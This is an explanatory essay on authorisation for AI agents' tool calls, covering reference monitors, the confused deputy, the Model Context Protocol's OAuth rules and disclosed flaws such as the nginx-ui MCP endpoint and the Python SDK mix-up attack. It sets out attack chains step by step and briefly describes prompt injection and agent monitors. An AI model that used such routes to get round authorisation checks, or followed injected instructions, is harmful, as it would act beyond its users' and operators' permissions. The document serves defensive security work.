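# Authorisation of AI agents' tool calls, and how plugins and protocols bypass it

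## How an agent's tool call reaches a handler, and why one check should guard them all

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model chooses from a list of tools, which are operations, such as reading a file or restarting a server, that it can request by name and with arguments. Each tool has a handler, the code that performs the operation. Authorisation means deciding whether a given caller may perform a given operation with given arguments.

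That decision has to happen somewhere between the request and the handler, and agent software often has several routes between the two. The same handler may serve a chat window, a plugin, a scheduled job and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications discover and call tools that separate programs offer. If a developer guards three of these routes and forgets the fourth, anyone who finds the fourth can use the tool. Security researchers disclosed a series of vulnerabilities of roughly this kind in 2025 and 2026. The remedy is a chokepoint, a single check that every route to every handler must pass. Computer scientists worked it out in the 1970s for machines that many people shared.

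### The path of one call

Suppose an engineer, Dana, asks an agent to restart a test server. The application sends the model her message and the list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments it takes. The model returns a structured request containing the name `restart_server` and a JSON object (a text format for structured data) that gives the host as `test-2`.

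The model never runs anything itself, according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The model emits a request, and either the developer's application or Anthropic's servers run the operation. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, but the vast majority of calls go to tools that developers wrote and run themselves. The model receives only the schema and the result for those tools.

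The runtime, the part of the application that drives the model, now parses the JSON and passes the name and arguments to the dispatcher, the code that chooses which handler to run. A dispatcher can be as small as the one in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a single branch on the tool's name that sends weather requests to the weather function and email requests to the email function, and raises an error for any other name. To act, the handler needs a credential, which might be a database password, an access token for a cloud service, or the permissions of the operating-system account under which the process runs. The result goes back to the model, which either answers Dana or repeats the loop by requesting another tool.

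None of these steps checks whether Dana may restart servers. OpenAI's sample dispatcher takes only a tool name and arguments. It doesn't receive the caller's identity, so it can't check Dana's permissions. That is fine for a tutorial that looks up the weather, but it makes the sample a poor template for a tool that restarts servers.

A schema check does not establish that a call is permitted. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls conform reliably to the schema, but if the schema requires only that the host be a string, the name of the main production server will pass. OpenAI also lets developers restrict a model to a subset of its tools. This is useful, but the restriction does not apply to a program that reaches the handler by another route.

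Relying on the model to refuse bad requests is a weak defence against prompt injection, in which text in an email, web page or other material the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) therefore treats every tool call as an access decision, and assumes an attacker who controls some of the content the agent reads. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, rightly requires the check to block a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it.

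### Who the caller is

An authorisation check must identify the caller, and who the caller is depends on where the handler runs. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) compares three arrangements.

The simplest arrangement puts the handlers inside the agent's own process, as functions that the runtime calls directly, with minimal isolation. The operating system identifies the caller as the agent's process, whoever typed the message. Dana's identity is only a value in the program's memory, and it is there only if the developer passed it along. Plugins that an agent loads at start-up also fit this arrangement, since they share the process and can often call the same functions.

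Huang and colleagues use "plugin" differently, for a remote service that the agent reaches through a predefined interface, typically over the web. There is a real boundary between the agent and this kind of plugin. Each request arrives with a credential attached, and the service can apply its own authentication and authorisation to it. The service treats the credential's owner as the caller. If the agent holds a separate token for each user, the caller on Dana's requests is Dana. If it holds one token for the whole company, the caller is always the company, and the service's check cannot distinguish Dana from the intern.

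MCP puts a third program in the middle. The AI application, which MCP calls the host, creates one client for each server it connects to, according to the Model Context Protocol's architecture guide. A local server typically serves a single client, while a remote server will typically serve many. The server holds the tools and the credentials, so a call has two hops and a different caller on each. The MCP server sees a client. The database or cloud service behind it sees the MCP server, and Huang and colleagues point out that it authorises requests on that identity alone, with no view of the agent that started them. (A server that kept separate credentials for each user could preserve the difference, at some cost in effort.)

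In their hypothetical, Facebook grants access to an MCP server that Google built, expecting that only Google's agents will call it. But anyone on the network can reach the server, and it does not verify who is calling. A stranger's agent can therefore act on Facebook with the permission meant for Google. The server failed to restrict that permission to Google's agents. The stranger stole no password, and Facebook's decision to grant access was sound in itself.

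Ordinary web software has less trouble here because the user-facing application sends the user's identity with each request. In an agent, a language model sits between the user and the request. It is often a stateless third-party model, and nobody should trust it to forward an identity faithfully. Huang and colleagues see this as the reason so many MCP servers obtain permission once, store it, and reuse it for any later request.

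### Who you are and what you may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides whether that caller may perform the requested action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the difference with an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list. Both agents have proved who they are, but the airline withholds the list from the reservation agent so that a supervisor reviews any police request for it.

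A valid token shows only that somebody issued it to somebody. A scope, a named permission such as "read" or "admin" attached to the token, helps only if some code compares it with the operation the caller requested. Developers of agent software understandably overlook this, because a login page or a token check is visible and easy to test, and the system feels secure once that part works.

The comparison must also cover the call's arguments, because permission to send email doesn't imply permission to send the payroll file to a particular address. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built a layer called IntentFlow that compares each argument that carries authority, such as a recipient, a file or a web endpoint, with what the user asked for and where the value came from. They tested it on 50 attacks in which the value came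 from a trusted source but the user had not authorised its use. IntentFlow stopped all 50, while a check on origin alone stopped none. A check in the style of CaMeL, an earlier design that derives the permitted flow of data from the user's request, also stopped all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

An origin check is unlikely to catch attacks whose values all have a good origin, so the 50 failures show a blind spot but don't measure how often attackers exploit it. A test with a live model planning the calls gives a little more sense of scale. In that test, 110 attacks led the model to propose 17 corrupted calls, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

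Sometimes the developer can have code supply a value that the model would otherwise choose. OpenAI's guide advises that if the application already knows which order a customer is viewing, the refund tool should have no order-number argument, and the code should supply the number. The guide recommends this to make function calls work better, but it also helps security, because injected text cannot redirect a refund to someone else's order if the model never supplies the order number.

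### The reference monitor

The idea of one unavoidable check comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported for a panel of experts that existing machines could not do this safely. Their defences were aimed at outsiders, but the new threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs inside the system. An agent that reads hostile web pages is in much the same position as that user.

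The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that tests every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program), and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements:

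- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The system must always invoke the monitor. Anderson argued that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to test. By the same reasoning, a plugin that can bypass the check and call an agent's handlers directly is part of the security apparatus. Someone should verify it as carefully as the check itself, though people rarely consider this when they install a plugin.

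Anderson's own example was the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would, but a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. Treating the supervisor as the monitor would not have rescued the design, because the supervisor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long and nobody could test that completely.

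The study also criticised checks that programmers add wherever they see a need, because nobody can determine whether every part of such a system that needs a control has one. Hiring people to break in can reveal flaws, but a failed attack does not show that the system has none.

Recent papers on agents adopt the concept but differ on where to put the monitor. Chinaei places it at the tool call and assumes that the agent interacts with the outside world only through tool calls. If that assumption fails, the monitor misses whatever the agent does by other routes. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host machine, at the layer where data enters and leaves, and runs it on every event in both directions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) monitors below the handler, at the system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system. That can catch a harmful action hidden inside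 an innocent-looking tool. But it is hard to tell the purpose of a system call from the call alone, so AgentBouncer adds the task and the tool call as context, and uses a language model to judge the cases that its fixed rules do not cover.

Even a perfect monitor depends on correct identities, rules and data. Anderson's concept assumes that every user is positively identified at all times, but does not provide that identification. If the system attributes a call to the wrong person, the monitor will apply the wrong row of the table. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule nobody wrote, and that a compromised address book can supply a wrong address even when the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up.

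### Every access, and refusal by default

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement that a system always invoke the monitor into a design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They drew two consequences that are important for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result if someone's authority changes.

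An MCP server that obtains permission once and reuses it for later callers fails on both counts. Even a careful design like AgentBouncer makes some compromises. It stores its language model's decisions for the rest of an agent's run, and can extend permission for one resource to everything beneath a parent of that resource. Asking a language model about every file access would presumably be slow, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to examine shortcuts like these.

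Their companion principle, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. They credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. The argument is that mistakes are then easier to notice. If a designer lists what callers may do and leaves something out, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and someone fixes the list. If the list instead says what callers may not do, an omission leaves everything working and nobody complains, so the hole stays open until someone hostile finds it.

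The default matters more for agents because their tools change. A plugin may register a new tool long after anyone last reviewed the policy. If the policy only lists prohibitions, every caller can use that tool immediately. OpenAI's sample dispatcher refuses unknown tool names, which is a limited fail-safe default, but it does not check who may call the known ones.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still base its decisions on the wrong party's authority. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he described as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

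Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in that directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

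The check ran and gave the right answer under its own rule. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The user can then do something that their own permissions do not allow, which is called privilege escalation.

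Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until someone granted the compiler the licence. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to act under, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

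Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket whose holder may use the object it names. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. Because each ticket both names a file and grants permission to write to it, a user with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

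An MCP server that holds a database password and takes requests from several people has the same problem as Tymshare's compiler, and so does an agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's draft page on tools addresses this problem for handles, which are identifiers that a server issues so that later calls can refer to the same item, such as a shopping basket. Under the draft, if a server authenticates its callers, having a handle does not give a caller the right to use it, and the server should check the caller's authorisation for that handle on every call.

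### A condition on code, and 48 places to break it

All of this comes down to a condition that a reviewer can test against a program. On every path from an entry point to a sensitive effect, a check for this caller and this call must come first. An entry point is anywhere a request can arrive. A sensitive effect is a file write, a payment, a restart. The check must evaluate something like

allow(caller, tool, arguments)

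for the call now in progress, and execution may continue only if the answer is yes.

The condition is demanding mainly because it covers every path to an operation, including those the developers did not have in mind. Huang and colleagues analyse MCP servers by following each tool call through the code to the operations it can reach. They describe this as hard because MCP servers lack the fixed points at which Android's operating system enforces permissions. Some servers put checks in handlers, others in dispatchers or helper functions, and some assemble their list of handlers only when they run. A check may also rely on a flag that somebody else's login set an hour ago, so the condition requires a check of this caller and this call.

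Scattered checks can satisfy the condition if together they cover every path to a handler. A single check satisfies it if it "dominates" all the handlers, a compiler term meaning that every path to them runs through the check. The reviewer then has to establish that the check is right and that nothing can reach a handler without passing through it. With scattered checks, the reviewer has to go through every combination of route and handler.

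An agent with twelve handlers and four routes to them (the chat loop, a plugin interface, an MCP endpoint and a scheduler) needs 4 × 12 = 48 checks if each route checks each handler separately. If developers have an independent 1% chance of forgetting each check, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. A fifth route brings the total to 60 checks and raises that chance to 45%. To reduce it to 1% with 48 checks, developers would have to forget no more than about one check in 4,800.

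Independence is assumed here for illustration, and real omissions probably cluster. A developer who adds a scheduler without thinking about permissions will miss all twelve checks at once. If each of the four routes fails as a block with probability 1%, the chance of at least one gap drops to 1 − 0.99^4, about 4%, but each gap exposes twelve handlers.

If one shared check is wrong with probability 1%, the chance of a gap is also 1%, provided that all four routes pass through it. But an error in the shared check can expose all 48 combinations at once. If every such error does so, the average number of exposed combinations is 0.48, the same as for scattered checks with the same error rate. Centralising still helps because an attacker usually needs only one gap, and because a team can test one small check far more thoroughly than 48, which should bring the 1% down. However, Saltzer and Schroeder's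 principle of least common mechanism is to avoid machinery on which all users depend, partly because every user has to be satisfied that it works.

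## What the Model Context Protocol requires, and what it leaves to each server

Teams often connect their agents to other people's tools through MCP, which handles only part of authorisation. The specification covers in detail how a client obtains a token and how a server recognises one. It has much less on what the holder of a valid token may do, so each server's developer has to decide and enforce that.

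### Five revisions

The protocol's maintainers name each revision by its date. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth.

The first version of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorisation framework. The protocol's original purpose partly explains the omission. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the body to which Anthropic gave the protocol, MCP began as a way for one application, such as Claude Desktop, to communicate with a program on the same machine. The application starts the server as a child process and exchanges text with it over the process's standard input and output (stdio), so nobody can connect to that channel from the network.

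The revision of 26 March 2025 added a login flow for remote servers. It is based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user authorise one application to act for them at another service without handing over a password. The user approves the request in a browser, and the application receives an access token to send with its requests. In the worked example from Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server is also the authorisation server, which logs users in and issues tokens, though developers could already run the two separately.

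According to Auth0, a company that sells login services, the revision of 18 June 2025 formalised the servers' roles, required clients to name the server for which they want a token, and added a page of security advice. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates the introduction of tokens bound to a single server to June 2025, although some company security teams believe they arrived in 2026. A server that still accepts tokens meant for other services has therefore been breaking the protocol's rules for well over a year.

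The Model Context Protocol revision of 25 November 2025 addressed the usual case in MCP, where the client and server have no prior relationship. It added a way for a client to identify itself with the web address of a document describing it, called a Client ID Metadata Document. The revision also sets out how a server can request further scopes when a call needs them.

The 2026 revision tightened the login flow. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a check on the authorisation server's identity, a ban on reusing a client's credentials at a different authorisation server, and the deprecation of dynamic client registration, in which a client requests an identity when it needs one. The maintainers also removed protocol-level sessions, so every request must now be self-contained.

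Sessions had made it easy to take the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. In July 2026 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, described servers built with the official Python software development kit (SDK) that passed a request to an existing session if it carried the session's identifier, without checking that it came from the user who had created the session. Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mcp package* (2026) covers a similar gap in the same kit's experimental handlers for background tasks, which acted on a task's identifier without checking which session had created the task. Developers could still take the same shortcut without sessions, because servers now issue handles instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers to store each handle together with a user ID taken from the verified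 token, so that other users can't use a handle they guess.

### How a client gets a token

Suppose Dana's company puts its restart tool on a remote MCP server, and she connects her agent to it for the first time. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the core of the current rules, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and points to a metadata document. It should also name the scopes that the request needs.
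2. The client reads the document, which lists one or more authorisation servers, and chooses one.
3. The client fetches that authorisation server's own metadata. This gives the addresses of its login page and its token endpoint (where clients collect tokens), and its issuer, the identifier by which it is known. The client records the issuer.
4. The client identifies itself, with an ID it already holds, with the address of its metadata document, or by dynamic registration.
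5. The client opens Dana's browser at the login page. The request names the MCP server in a parameter called `resource`, and includes a value derived from a fresh secret. Dana logs in and approves.
6. The browser brings back a one-time authorisation code and, if the authorisation server supports it, the issuer. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded and stops if the two differ.
7. The client exchanges the code, the fresh secret and the `resource` value for an access token, which it then sends with every request.

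The fresh secret belongs to a scheme called PKCE. It makes a stolen code useless to a thief who doesn't also have the secret.

The `resource` parameter, defined in the standard RFC 8707, lets the authorisation server mark a token with its audience, the server it is meant for. The MCP server must check that it is the audience and refuse the token if it isn't. To see why, suppose Dana also uses a calendar server that has a dishonest operator and relies on the same login service as the restart server. The calendar server receives one of Dana's tokens with every call. If the restart server accepted any valid token from that login service, the calendar's operator could use Dana's token to restart machines in her name.

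Audience binding depends on the client, the authorisation server and the MCP server. The client must request it and the MCP server must check it, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that the authorisation server may not support it. Clients must send the parameter requesting it even then. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience must reject it or verify in another way that the token was meant for that server.

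The official software has lagged behind these rules. Zuplo's *MCP TypeScript SDK 1.29.0*, last checked on 31 July 2026, found that this version sends `resource` only if the server publishes its metadata document, and doesn't check the issuer in the login response. According to Zuplo, most libraries use the 1.x releases. On 20 October, the project published five security advisories for the TypeScript kit, which Cornelißen (2026) summarised in *MCP-SDK*. One of them, CVE-2026-111771, concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for another service. It affected versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package. Developers who relied on the official kit for the mandatory audience check did not get it, and the repaired versions help only if the developer also changes a setting.

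### Scopes, and whether anyone must check each tool

A token that passes the audience check may still lack the right scope. If Dana's token carries `files:read` and she calls a tool that writes a file, the server should return status 403 and list the scopes the operation needs. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the missing ones, Dana approves the addition, and the client retries the call. The server may work out the required scopes from the call's arguments, so it could require one scope to restart `test-2` and another to restart a production machine. This comes close to the full check of caller, tool and arguments.

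In specifications like this one, "must" is absolute, while "should" lets a developer depart from a rule for a good reason. Authorisation is optional. A server that supports it over HTTP should follow the rules above. A server that runs over stdio should not follow them, and should take its credentials from its environment instead. The June 2025 text already contained these three rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

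A server that supports authorisation under these rules must validate the token and its audience. Refusing a call with a 403 when the token lacks the required scope is only a "should", and no rule on the authorisation pages explicitly tells a server to check permission for each tool. Two rules come close. Servers must take account of scope hierarchies, in which a broad scope such as `admin` includes narrower ones, when they decide whether a token is sufficient for an operation. This implies a decision for each operation but doesn't require one. Servers must also "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties". That rule is broad, but it concerns returned data, and a call that restarts a machine returns hardly any. A server could therefore validate every token, let every valid token call every tool, and arguably comply. The security advice lists treating a token's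 scopes as sufficient, without authorisation logic on the server, as a common mistake, but this is weaker than a requirement.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server require different scopes for different tool arguments, but the developer has to write extra code to do this. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) argues that scopes control who can access a server, not whether an agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments. This is a fair description of what a developer gets without the extra code, but it overstates the protocol's limits.

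The fallback for scopes also tends to produce broad tokens. If the server's first refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it will need, and that the user can narrow the request on the consent screen. If the developer has published `admin` and Dana approves the full request, as she probably will, her agent will hold an administrator's token when it only needs to read a log file. Anyone who steals that token will also have administrator access. The maintainers therefore advise developers to publish a minimal list and ask for more scopes when a privileged call arrives. Even well-chosen scopes only protect routes where the server checks them. One server's developers enforced scopes only in the handler for one revision of the protocol, which left calls made under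 other revisions unchecked.

The 2026 revision makes it easier to put a check in front of a server. Every HTTP request must now carry the tool's name in a header. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this lets a gateway, a program through which all traffic to a server passes, authorise calls by tool name without reading the body. Servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match, since otherwise a caller could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a dangerous one's in the body. A gateway that reads only the tool's name still can't distinguish `test-2` from production, unless the developer uses a new option to copy that argument into a header as well. Calls that reach the handler by stdio or from a scheduler don't pass through the gateway at all.

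### Why a server may not pass a token on

To restart a machine, the MCP server has to call the company's cloud provider. The specification forbids the easiest way to do this, which is to forward the token that Dana's client sent, a practice it calls token passthrough. To access another service, the server may act as an OAuth client of that service and obtain a separate token there.

Forwarding works only if the MCP server and the cloud provider both accept the same token, which means that at least one of them isn't checking the token's audience. Dana's client could then send the token directly to the cloud provider, bypassing the MCP server and any rate limits, request validation or monitoring it applies. In the terms of the previous section, passthrough opens a second route to the operation that lacks the server's checks.

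The *Security Best Practices* page adds several practical objections. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart when they present tokens that another service issued, and the cloud provider's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source, so an investigator can't reconstruct who did what. Someone with a stolen token can take data out through the server. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others. A server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and separate tokens make those easier to add.

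Using a separate token does not ensure that a server acts within each user's permissions. A server that uses one cloud token for all users is still a confused deputy unless it first checks what each user is allowed to do.

### How a proxy can lend one client's consent to another

The maintainers have described in detail one confused-deputy attack involving MCP servers that act as a proxy for another company's online service. If that service doesn't let unknown clients register themselves, the operator of the MCP server registers with it once, by hand, and receives a fixed client ID, as Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains. The MCP server then runs its own authorisation server for MCP clients, so it acts as their login service while being an ordinary client of the online service.

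The attack requires all four of these conditions: the proxy uses one fixed ID with the online service, the proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, the online service stores the user's consent in a browser cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask the user to consent to each MCP client separately.

Suppose Dana approves such a proxy on the online service's consent screen, and a cookie in her browser records her approval. Later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy, using a return address they control, and sends Dana a link that starts a login for that client. When she clicks it, the online service receives the same proxy ID as before, along with the cookie, so it skips the consent screen and sends an authorisation code to the proxy. The proxy exchanges the code for a token, issues its own code for the attacker's client, and sends that code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges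 it for a token at the MCP server and can now use the online service as Dana. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and holds the secret.

The online service applied its own rule correctly, since Dana had consented to the proxy. But she had not consented to every client that might use it. Only the proxy, not the online service, can identify the client making a request, so the fix has to be in the proxy. Before it sends the browser on, the proxy must check whether this user has approved this client. If not, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes and the return address. It must also check that the return address exactly matches the registered one.

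The fix also depends on the order of these steps. A proxy sets a random value in the browser so that it can recognise the login when it comes back. If it sets that value before Dana approves, an attacker can craft a request that skips the consent page. Obsidian Security reported one-click account takeovers in real MCP servers that act as proxies in this way.

### A client that followed the wrong directions

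In the login flow, the client learns where to log in from a server that it may have no reason to trust. Ordinary OAuth has many applications dealing with one login service, whereas a single MCP client deals with many servers, each of which can direct it to a different login service. An attacker who controls one login service may try to make the client send it a code or token that belongs to an honest one, which is called a mix-up attack. In its announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) said it added the issuer check in step 6 because such attacks are prevalent in this arrangement.

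A flaw in the official Python SDK shows how much that check depends on the steps before it. The SDK's maintainers published advisory GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99 in September 2026 (The Hacker News, *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials*, 2026). Some older discovery paths in the SDK did not check the authorisation server's identity. A malicious MCP server could name an authorisation server that the attacker ran, or serve metadata that named the user's real login service but gave the attacker's address for the token endpoint. The client would then send the attacker its authorisation code, its PKCE secret and its client secret, the long-lived password the application uses to identify itself. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, used the stolen credentials in a test to obtain a valid token from the real service.

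The second variant could also defeat the comparison in step 6. Dana sees the genuine login page and approves. The response carries the genuine issuer, which matches the name the client copied from the false metadata, so the client sends the code to the attacker. The specification warns that the comparison gives no protection if the client took the expected issuer from an unvalidated source. So the client has to check earlier, in step 3, that the metadata names the issuer it asked for. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the issuer check describes this metadata rule as restating a requirement from an existing internet standard.

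The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Applications were vulnerable if they used the SDK's OAuth support as a client over HTTP and could connect to a server they did not fully control. Local stdio clients and servers built with the SDK were not affected. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for programs that log in with no person present, and 6.5 for those where someone has to start the sign-in.

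Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but for unattended programs, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". These programs receive no browser response to compare, and their credentials come from the developer, who has to specify which login service they belong to. When `issuer` is set, the login stops if the MCP server directs the program to any other service, according to the Model Context Protocol's SDK documentation. Without it, the upgraded SDK still follows the server's directions, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning, but Python hides warnings of that kind by default.

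A client that does everything right is still only partly protected during interactive logins, because it may proceed without checking the issuer if the authorisation server neither sends its issuer nor advertises that it does. The maintainers expect a future revision to require authorisation servers to send it.

### Local servers and the dispute over stdio

None of this applies to a server that runs over stdio. It receives no token, so it has no audience or scopes to check, and it uses whatever credentials it finds in its environment, such as an API key. The maintainers still recommend stdio for local servers because only the client that started the process can access the server. A malicious web page may be able to reach a local server that listens over HTTP, so the server's developer should restrict access with a token or an operating-system mechanism.

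The weak point of stdio comes before the first tool call, when the client starts a server by running a command from a configuration. Whoever writes the configuration therefore chooses a program that will run with the client's privileges. In April 2026 OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. Anthropic replied that it was expected behaviour and needed the user's permission.

There is a good case for Anthropic's view, because a client can't start a local program without running a command, and the protocol has no general way to know which commands are harmful. The *Security Best Practices* page takes much the same position, describing stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" and relying on consent. A client that offers one-click installation must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for explicit approval. The page recommends, but does not require, running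 the server in a sandbox, which would limit the damage from a harmful command.

The case for OX Security's view is that consent works only if the person giving it understands the command and has the right to run it on that machine. Someone who wants a weather tool is unlikely to understand a long line of shell code. If a hosted product lets customers configure a server on a web page and then runs the command on its own machine, a customer's approval doesn't authorise the command, because the customer has no authority over that machine. The maintainers themselves warn about proxies that start stdio servers on request, because an attacker who steals a proxy's token through a malicious script can make the proxy run any command its privileges allow. A consent rule protects users only if developers implement it, but a safer default in the official SDKs would reach every application built on them.

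Anthropic's answer is sound for a developer who types a command into a file on their own laptop, but much less convincing once the configuration can come from someone else, which is common now that people install servers from links and shared files. An application that accepts such configurations in effect lets their writers run any program, so it should authorise changes to them at least as strictly as it authorises use of its most dangerous tool.

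## nginx-ui: two web addresses, one handler and one missing check

When the maintainers of nginx-ui added MCP to their program, they put a login check on one web address but forgot to put it on the other. The resulting vulnerability is CVE-2026-33032.

Nginx is a widely used web server that often forwards visitors' requests to a company's other services, so whoever writes its configuration decides where the traffic goes. Nginx-ui is an open-source program for editing that configuration, managing certificates and restarting the server from a browser. Its MCP support lets an AI assistant do the same work. Yotam Perkal of the security company Pluto Security found the flaw in early March 2026, during research on MCP software.

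### One connection, two addresses

Nginx-ui used an older MCP transport built on Server-Sent Events, a web standard that lets a server hold a response open and keep sending messages down it. The stream runs only from server to client, so the client needs a second address for its own messages. Pluto Security (2026) describes the exchange:

1. The client connects to `/mcp` and leaves the connection open.
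2. The server sends back a second address, `/mcp_message`, with a session identifier attached.
3. The client posts each tool call to that second address, with the identifier.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result through the open stream.

Every tool call arrives at the message address. Pluto attributes the mistake to developers thinking that the stream is the connection that needs protecting and that the message address only passes data along. This is a guess, but a plausible one.

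Nginx-ui's router, the code that matches web addresses to functions, gave each address its own list of checks:

```
/mcp          -> IP allowlist -> authentication -> ServeHTTP
/mcp_message  -> IP allowlist -> ServeHTTP
```

`ServeHTTP`, which web developers would call a handler, acts as the dispatcher for tool calls. Both routes led to it, but only one authenticated the caller.

### An allowlist that let everyone in

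The remaining check on the message address compared the caller's IP address with a list of permitted ones. The list is empty on a new installation, and the code treated an empty list as permission for everyone. It also let through any request whose IP address it could not determine, even if an administrator had filled in the list. Engineers call this failing open, the opposite of a fail-safe default.

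Letting an empty allowlist admit every address is reasonable when users must also log in. The allowlist is usually an optional extra, and a fresh installation that refused every remote address would lock out an owner setting it up from another machine. Without the login, the only protection was an allowlist that nobody had switched on. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *nginx-ui's Unauthenticated MCP Endpoint Allows Remote Nginx Takeover* (2026), recommends adding the missing authentication and also suggests refusing everyone when the list is empty.

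### Twelve tools

Anyone who got a message through could call all 12 of nginx-ui's MCP tools. Seven change the server: they create, modify or rename a configuration file, make a directory, switch a site on or off, reload the configuration, and restart nginx. The other five read from it. They list the configuration files, return the contents of one, show the history of changes, give the path of the configuration directory, and report the server's status.

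The tool that creates a file also reloads nginx in the same call, so the new configuration takes effect before anybody can review it. An attacker could use it to route visitors' traffic through their own machine, record the credentials that administrators send, or take nginx offline with an invalid file, along with every service behind it. The reading tools aren't harmless either, because configuration files reveal internal addresses and the location of certificates. (The advisory also mentions deleting configuration files. None of the 12 tools does that, though overwriting a file would do much the same damage.)

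### What an attacker needed first

Pluto's detailed account of the attack describes two requests, and the first, which opens the session at `/mcp`, includes a secret. Much of the coverage makes the attack sound easier than it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* (2026) describes a takeover through "a single unauthenticated API request", and Pluto's own summary is similar. SC Media's *Nginx-ui MCP missing authentication flaw actively exploited* (2026) correctly says that the attacker needed a session identifier.

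Nginx-ui relied on a library called mcp-go for the transport, and mcp-go's message function rejects a request that has no session identifier, or one that matches no open stream. The identifier contains 122 random bits, which gives about 5 × 10^36 possibilities, so nobody will guess it. A caller also could not open a session through the unguarded address, because `ServeHTTP` opens streams only for requests to `/mcp`. The sample request in the advisory has no identifier, so a real server would presumably have returned an error.

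The secret in the first request is the node secret, which nginx-ui servers use to recognise one another. A companion flaw, CVE-2026-27944, exposed it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27944* (2026), versions before 2.3.3 let anyone download a full backup without logging in, and put the decryption keys in a header of the same response. The backup held users' credentials, private keys and, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, the node secret. An attacker with only network access could therefore download the backup, extract the secret, open a session and call the tools.

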